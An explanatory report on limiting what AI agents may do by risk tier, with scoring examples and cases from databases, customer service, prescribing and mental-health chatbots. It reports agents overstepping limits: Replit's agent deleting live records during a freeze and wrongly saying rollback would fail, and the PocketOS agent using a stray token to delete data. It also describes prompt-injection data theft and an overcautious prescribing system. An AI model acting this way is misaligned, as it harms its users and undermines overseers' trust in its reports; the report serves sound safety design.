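Blast estimates how much a change could affect, novelty measures how far it departs from familiar safe changes, and coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise whatever it touches. The agent may go ahead only if the change complies with policy, passes the technical checks and scores no higher than the threshold for the agent's level of autonomy.

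Suppose each quantity runs from 0 to 1, the weights are 0.5 for blast radius, 0.2 for novelty and 0.3 for missing test coverage, and the threshold is 0.3. A small, familiar change with a blast radius of 0.02, a novelty of 0.1 and test coverage of 0.9 scores 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.06, so the agent can make it. If no test covers the lines it touches, the same change scores 0.33, which is over the threshold. A developer could therefore give the agent more freedom by writing better tests, without changing the model.

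The survey also describes four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the agent only searches and summarises. At the second it runs diagnostic queries, at the third it drafts changes and carries out a few approved ones, and at the highest it makes repairs continuously within a narrow range. Each level has its own permitted tools, gates, spending limits and plans for undoing changes, and a list of evidence the agent must collect before it acts. For the furniture shop, that list could require the assistant to look up the order and any earlier refunds before it proposes a payment. Software can confirm from the log that these look-ups took place without judging the model's reasoning.

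Bilal and colleagues present the equations as templates and haven't tested them as a system. The weights matter as much as the form of the equations, and each organisation would have to set them from its own records.

### How far developers let agents act

Published systems mostly stay at the cautious end of this scale. Bilal and colleagues found 13 complete, evaluated systems that used a language model for network or IT operations. Eight could only read and diagnose, five could propose changes or carry out a limited range of them, and none had broad control with independent safeguards.

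There was also much less evidence from real operations for the systems that could change something. Only one of those five had it, compared with six of the eight read-only systems, and the other four ran in test environments. None of the 13 studies tested the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback, so the survey found no independent assessment of the mechanism that its low-risk tier depends on. Thirteen systems are too few to represent the industry, and companies may run others they haven't described publicly.

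The Model Context Protocol project describes two groups of users. Developers of autonomous agents regard confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large organisations want more detailed tool labels than the protocol offers. Most agent applications trust any server the user has chosen to install. As of March 2026, none displayed the labels in their approval prompts, where they might have helped users decide. About 17% of users had turned on the read-only mode that GitHub offers for its tools.

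Later exceptions can also undo a developer's careful tiers. For example, Claude Code users who approved every Python program in advance effectively moved nearly every action into the lowest tier.

### Tools that span several tiers

A single rating for a tool makes sense only if all its uses are about equally serious. A shell can list the files in a folder or erase them. If the developer rates the shell as high-risk, users have to approve every listing and soon stop reading the requests. With a low-risk rating, the agent can erase files without asking.

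The shop's refund function also spans risk tiers, because it can pay £5 or £800. Software can assign the tier based on the amount, or the developer can split the function into one that pays up to £50 and another that only creates a proposal. Splitting is safer if each function has its own payment account, because the bank or payment service then enforces the limit even if the shop's software has a bug.

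Rating the arguments works less well for a shell, because a command's effect may depend on files the reviewer hasn't seen. OWASP warns that even a tool meant to run one command may fail to block others. A developer can instead move common harmless uses, such as reading a project file, into separate tools, and use a sandbox to confine whatever still needs the shell.

An action in the right tier can still be the wrong choice. Suppose a customer has bought the same lamp twice, once for £30 and once for £45, and writes that "the lamp" is broken. Either refund would pass every check in tier 2. Bilal and colleagues propose that when two network changes pass all the checks but have different effects, the agent must ask which one the person wants. The assistant should likewise ask which lamp broke, even though both refunds are small.

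### Harmless tools in harmful combinations

An attacker can steal data through an agent that can read private data, read untrusted text and send messages to the outside. Simon Willison, the developer who proposed the dual-model pattern, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Researchers demonstrated such an attack with a calendar tool, a tool that ran code and a calendar event containing hostile instructions. Reading a calendar may belong in a low risk tier, but it becomes dangerous when the same agent can run code that sends data out.

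The refund assistant has all three abilities within tier 1, because it reads order records, reads customers' messages, and sends answers. The permissions in that tier limit the danger. If the assistant can read only one customer's orders and write only to that customer, a hostile message can't make it reveal anyone else's orders.

Rating every combination of tools by hand is impractical, because ten tools form 120 sets of three and users often add tools from several sources in one session. Software could track the combinations if each tool carried a label for each of the three abilities. It could then restrict outgoing messages once the agent has read untrusted text, much as FIDES does. Five proposals for new labels or related features were open in March 2026, and several were intended to make such tracking possible.

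An action's tier would then depend on the session as well as the tool. Sending an email could be tier 1 when the agent has read only its user's request, but tier 3 after it has opened a stranger's attachment.

### Wrong labels

The author of a malicious server can label a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, tells applications never to base decisions about tool use on labels from untrusted servers. The protocol project also warns that labels don't enforce anything. A developer who needs to be sure that a tool can't send data out should block its network access.

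A label can be wrong even when whoever wrote it was honest. Whether a tool reaches "outside" depends on where the server runs, so a tool that contacts another computer might be internal for one company and external for another. People can also rate the same tool differently, as Waghmare and Sufi's review of their draft classes showed. An application can reduce the damage by accepting a claim that a tool is safe only from a server its operator trusts. It can accept a warning from any server, since a false warning only causes an unnecessary prompt.

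### Small refunds that add up

A limit on each refund doesn't limit the total, as with the fake supplier's invoices. A thousand false claims of £49 would cost the shop £49,000, even though each refund belongs in tier 2. The agent may also split a large payment itself, as one did in Yu and colleagues' test.

OWASP recommends limiting how often an agent can act, but describes this as a way to reduce damage, not prevent it. The shop can base its limit on its usual number of refunds. If it averages 20 small refunds a day and genuine claims arrive independently, it would make more than 35 on fewer than one day in a thousand. A limit of 35 would therefore rarely affect honest customers, and it would cap the loss at £1,750 a day. The shop should send the 36th claim to an employee instead of rejecting it, because the customer may well deserve the money.

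A patient fraudster can stay below the daily limit. Ten false claims of £50 every day would cost £182,500 over a year, and many of those days would look normal. So the shop also needs to track totals for each customer and over longer periods, and should investigate if the average number of claims rises. Accounts that send refunds to the same card should count as one customer.

### When to loosen a tier

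OpenAI recommends human oversight of high-risk actions until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. It doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough, but the shop can work that out for refunds between £50 and £500 using the same method as for the earlier break-even.

Suppose a shop pays £2 for an employee to review each proposed refund, and a wrong refund loses £200 on average. If the employee catches every mistake, the review pays for itself when more than 1% of proposed refunds are wrong. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the shop needs a random sample of about 300 proposals with no mistakes, or about 630 with two. If the employee catches only half of the wrong refunds, the break-even rate rises to 2%.

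The same method becomes impractical for rare disasters. If a mistake costs £50,000, a £2 review pays for itself if the agent makes at least one such mistake per 25,000 proposals, and the shop would need about 75,000 proposals without a mistake to justify dropping the review. Developers will rarely have that much evidence about an agent, so they should look for ways to make the mistake less costly.

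The shop also needs a reliable way to tell which proposals were wrong. It can have an employee decide a random sample of cases without seeing the assistant's proposals, then compare the decisions. This is a better test than a record of approvals, because employees sometimes approve without looking. Bilal and colleagues recommend reporting the number of safety failures together with the number of opportunities for failure, and giving a cautious range when failures are rare instead of claiming that there is no risk. They also recommend separate results for different model versions and types of change. After three hundred correct refunds for lamps, the shop still knows little about how well the assistant handles refunds for sofas, and it should restart the count when it replaces the model.

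Evidence gathered while reviews are in place may not hold once they stop. Some of the models Shang and colleagues tested acted less safely after the researchers removed a check. The shop can raise the limit gradually, for example from £50 to £100, and keep reviewing a random sample. It should decide beforehand what would make it lower the limit, such as two wrong refunds in a month or a sudden increase in claims.

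A developer can also justify a lower tier by changing the action. If the shop holds each refund for a day, an employee who notices a mistake can cancel it before it is paid. The delay makes the customer wait, and it helps only if someone checks the pending refunds and the cancellation works. The shop should therefore test cancellation with a real payment to its own card before relying on it.

An assistant's success with ordinary requests is weak evidence that it can resist attacks. A year of genuine requests to change bank details would reveal little about whether it can recognise a thief, and a thief can keep trying until one request succeeds. Changing bank details should stay in tier 4 until the shop can confirm the customer's identity without relying on the model.

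## Restrictions in databases, customer service, prescribing and mental health support

The furniture shop denies its assistant access to customers' bank details before any thief has tried to change them. Companies that run real agents have often set such limits only after something went wrong.

### Databases

Replit builds and hosts applications from a user's description in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days building an application with Replit's agent. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to the *production database*, which holds live data, while it was still developing the application. It could therefore change or delete live records.

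Lemkin had told the agent to freeze all changes. After some of its queries returned nothing, it ran commands that deleted 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data by hand (Fortune, 2025). An agent's claim about whether its action can be undone is therefore poor evidence, and a developer has to test the rollback.

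The freeze existed only as text in the agent's prompt, so it did not act as a restriction. The database never received that text and ran any valid command the agent's account had permission to run. If the freeze had switched that account to read-only, the same command would have produced an error.

Replit responded by changing the permissions. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced automatic separation of development and production databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation as a beta feature at first. Replit's documentation now says that the agent can't modify the production database. Masad also announced better rollback and a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code.

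The separation reduces the range of tasks the agent can handle, because an owner who wants to correct live records now has to edit them without it. The agent can still affect live data when the owner publishes a new version, because Replit then copies the agent's structural changes, including deleted columns and tables, from the development database to the production database. If the agent removes a column of phone numbers from the test data and the owner publishes without noticing, the real phone numbers could disappear too.

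In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, says the agent was Cursor, a coding program, running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing, it found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It took an access token from an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request. The deletion took nine seconds, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that it caused a 30-hour outage.

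Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. He had also given the agent written safety rules. When he asked it for an explanation, it quoted a rule against running destructive "git" commands unless asked, and admitted breaking it. Git is a program for managing versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover a deletion at a hosting company. The admission is also weak evidence about what caused the deletion, since a model can write a plausible but inaccurate explanation afterwards. Crane's broader conclusion, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", doesn't depend on the admission, because Railway accepted the request even though the rules were in the prompt.

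Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane wrote his statement when his newest usable backup seemed to be three months old. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports, but too late to prevent disruption. Customers had already arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane had spent a day reconstructing those bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

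Crane and Railway disagree about the tokens. Crane says every token had full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Those tokens limit where an agent can act, but Crane also wants limits on which operations it can perform. A token limited to the staging environment should have protected the live data, and one that could only manage domains would have protected the test data too.

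Before the incident, users had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made on Railway's website, but a deletion requested through its API took effect at once. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour window to the API. This barely inconveniences users unless they need the data gone immediately, and the agent can still request every deletion it could before. The window protects volumes but not the records inside them, which an agent with the database's password could still erase.

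Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, where he says a predefined set of tools makes it impossible for them to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because the PocketOS agent got around the safeguards on Railway's website by writing its own request with a token it had found. The predefined tools would not have stopped it while it could still write such requests.

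### Customer service

Agentforce is Salesforce's product for building business agents, including ones that answer customers. Salesforce says that in the earlier design, the model made every decision during the conversation, from interpreting the request to choosing the next action, and nothing guaranteed a particular path. Shrivastava (2026) points out in *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals* that a developer can tell a model to verify customers before sharing order details but can't be sure it will do so every time. If the model skips the check, a stranger might learn what a customer bought and where the order is going. Salesforce also lists loan approvals, inventory transfers and patient triage as procedures that shouldn't vary from one run to the next.

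The best-known failure was much milder. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that Vivint, a home security company, had instructed its Agentforce agent to send a satisfaction survey after each conversation, but the agent sometimes didn't. Vivint and Salesforce solved the problem by using ordinary code to trigger the survey. In the same report, a Salesforce executive said that models start to skip instructions when given more than about eight.

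Developers can script a step even when the stakes are low, if the right action is always the same. For example, failing to send a survey after a conversation does almost no harm, so the consequences alone wouldn't justify a restriction. But the survey should go out after every conversation, so a fixed step handles every case.

Salesforce's general solution is Agent Script, a language that combines fixed steps with a model's replies. Winkelmeyer (2025) announced it as a pilot, with a public beta planned for November 2025. According to Salesforce Ben, a trade site, the scripted part enforces business rules, performs calculations and runs critical processes, while the model interprets what people write. The site adds that Agent Script doesn't replace the existing way of setting up agents.

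For an order enquiry, the script could check the customer's identity, store the result, and make the order look-up available only if the check succeeded. The model would still interpret a message such as "where's my stuff?" and word the reply. An impostor couldn't talk the model into skipping the check, because the script controls access to the look-up. The model could still misread the order and promise the wrong delivery date.

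A company can script only part of what an agent does. Kharrat, a product director at Salesforce, sets out six levels of control. At the first, the model chooses actions without instructions. The second adds instructions, the third grounding in the company's data, the fourth variables, the fifth fixed actions, and the sixth Agent Script.

Scripting works badly for people whose situations the script's author didn't anticipate. Suppose the identity check texts a code to the customer's phone, and a customer writes because someone has stolen that phone. A freer agent might accept other proof of who she is, but an impostor would ask for the same exception. The script needs a way to transfer such cases to an employee, and the company needs employees available to take them.

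Shrivastava describes the result as "the perfect balance" of fixed logic and generative power, and Winkelmeyer says developers can use it to build reliable agents for their most complex tasks. To judge these claims, which come from the seller, a buyer would need to know how often agents skip required steps and how many customers get what they asked for, both with and without the scripts.

### Prescribing

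Utah restricted a prescribing system from Doctronic, a telehealth company, before any patient used it. The system can renew existing prescriptions, at first only with a doctor's approval. The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

The system can ask patients questions in ordinary language, but it has only a few consequential outputs. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The drug must also be on a fixed list of 192 numbered entries, although press reports give 190 or 191.

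Patients first prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The system matches the name and drug, then checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over. Otherwise, the system asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It must escalate cases that are complex, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor, and each renewal includes a notice to the pharmacist that it came from an AI system.

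Both kinds of mistake can be serious. The list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. Wrongly renewing one of them might keep a patient on it after it has become unsafe, and wrongly refusing a renewal might leave a patient unprotected against a stroke. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's chief executives, says that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. He attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. Even if both figures are right, they don't show how many deaths this system could prevent.

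The fixed list rules out many dangerous renewals, but not all. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the programme excludes pain management drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables. The list still contains ordinary painkillers such as ibuprofen, and a headache medicine with butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming. For most drugs, it also gives no dose or form. Ketorolac is on the list, and its US label limits the tablets to five days of use. The list would therefore permit a mistaken 30-day renewal of the tablets, and the system's questions or a doctor would have to catch it.

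The agreement relaxes the review in three phases. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after it is made. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Some press accounts describe these steps differently, including Becker's, which reports that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug.

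Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase received a seriously wrong renewal, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without a serious error, it could still be as high as about 0.24%, or 240 serious errors in 100,000 cases. The sample reviews in the third phase therefore matter as much as the decision to enter that phase.

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing.

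| System's decision | Share of requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | 91% | 9% wanted more information |
| Pass to a doctor | 28% | 69% | 31% thought it too cautious |

A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This method could only raise the agreement rate, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had accepted. The doctors also relied on the information the system had gathered, so they might not have known about a symptom it failed to ask about. The sample was small, and the state has started an independent review.

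Unnecessary escalations, a rough measure of lost coverage, made up 31% of 28%, or about 9% of all requests. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state's AI office calls this overcaution appropriate for a new system and says it isn't in a hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, says the company can tune the system to approve more.

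A refusal isn't always a loss, though. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), the reporter asked for a refill that would normally have been eligible, but the system sent the case to a doctor by video. The reporter then declined the prescription because they had refilled it recently.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit yet. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses that a hostile user could exploit. The office said safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances.

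In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the programme. They argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, and complained that they had learned of the programme only after it began. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a doctor was still approving every renewal. That reason applies only to the first phase. It also assumes that the doctors keep reading carefully when they agree with nine renewals in ten, which the approval fatigue among Claude Code's users gives reason to doubt.

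According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford raised the concern in *JAMA Health Forum* that once a system is in use, its developer may be able to make large changes with less scrutiny than the original received. Pavelle already hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss after the system has proved safe. Mello also finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient.

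Better information might help more than a shorter list of drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. A record could show whether a patient actually had the blood test she thinks she had, without removing any drug from the list.

As long as a doctor reviews and approves every renewal, the programme can save only some of the time spent on questions and can't operate without doctors. After seven months it was still in its first phase.

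*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived those requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state's experiment now also includes pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI.

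### Mental health support

A chatbot that supports people with mental health problems may have no tools. Its words are the consequential action, so limiting its tools or permissions does little to make it safe. The main way to restrict it is to have people write its replies in advance.

Tessa, a chatbot offered by the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), at first led users through a programme about body image with replies that researchers had written. Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) tested it in a trial with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder. After three months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen more among women who used Tessa than among those on a waiting list. The difference was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, but women who used Tessa were also less likely to develop an eating disorder.

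A scripted chatbot can still give unsuitable replies. Chan and colleagues (2022) studied Tessa's conversations and describe a user who wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends. Tessa encouraged her to keep recognising her great qualities, which was a badly wrong reply to that message, though it was harmless in most conversations.

In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had recovered from an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Doctors give similar advice to many patients who need to lose weight, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NPR reported that Cass, which operated Tessa, had added generated answers in an upgrade the year before. NEDA said it had not known about or approved the change, while Cass said its contract allowed it.

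The trial's results therefore no longer applied to the system people were using. Mello's worry about later changes to the Utah system had already come true with Tessa. Switching off the generated answers could have restored the tested version, but NEDA withdrew Tessa altogether. It was also about to close its human-run helpline, so users lost two sources of support at nearly the same time.

Scripting also has a drawback if generated replies help people more. Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran the first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and gave about half of them access to Therabot for four weeks while the others waited. Symptoms of depression improved by about 0.85 standard deviations more with Therabot, and symptoms of anxiety and eating disorders also improved more. Participants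 used Therabot for more than six hours on average.

Staff monitored the conversations throughout the trial. They stepped in 15 times over concerns about a participant's safety, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply, such as medical advice. Therabot had 106 users, so at the same rate a service with 100,000 users would need about 12,000 corrections. The trial is evidence for a generative system under close supervision, which few commercial chatbots have.

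The gap between 0.85 and 0.2 doesn't show how much scripting reduces a chatbot's benefit, because Therabot's participants mostly had symptoms to treat, while Tessa's trial aimed to prevent an illness. Comparison with a waiting list also makes any treatment look more effective, because the people on the list get nothing. Woebot, a largely scripted chatbot, reduced depression by 0.44 standard deviations more than an e-book did in a two-week trial of 70 students (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017). A review by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found larger average benefits from generative chatbots than from those that choose among stored replies, but few of the trials it covered tested a generative chatbot.

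Campellone and colleagues (2025), working at the company behind Woebot, randomly assigned 160 adults to use a scripted or a partly generative version of a mental health chatbot for two weeks. The two groups reported similar satisfaction. The trial was too short and too small to show whether one version treats depression better, so the benefit lost by scripting is still unknown, though it could be large for people whom a script misunderstands.

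In the US, Illinois banned AI systems from conducting therapy in August 2025, although licensed therapists may use them for administrative work. Utah instead requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and limits what companies can do with users' data. When the FDA's advisers discussed generative mental health devices in November 2025, the agency had not yet authorised any. Regulation can also drive scripted systems off the market. Woebot's app closed in June 2025, and its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of obtaining FDA authorisation.

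### Which restriction addressed which failure

Replit and Utah limited what the system could do, Salesforce fixed the order of some steps, and Railway made an action reversible. Only Railway's change left the agent able to do everything it could before. NEDA could not do the same, because nobody can take back advice that someone has already read.

| Deployment | Failure or risk | Main restriction or remedy | What can still go wrong |
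|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent deleted live records during a freeze | The agent has no permission to change live data | The owner publishes a harmful change to the database's structure |
| PocketOS and Railway | The agent found a token that could delete anything | Users can undo a deletion for 48 hours | An agent erases records inside the database |
| Agentforce | Agents skip steps that they should always take | Code runs those steps in a fixed order | The model writes a wrong answer after the right steps |
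| Utah's prescriptions | The system might renew an unsafe drug | A fixed drug list, escalation rules and review by doctors | A listed drug no longer suits the patient |
| Tessa | Generated diet advice reached people at risk | NEDA withdrew the chatbot | People go without support, or use a less suitable chatbot |
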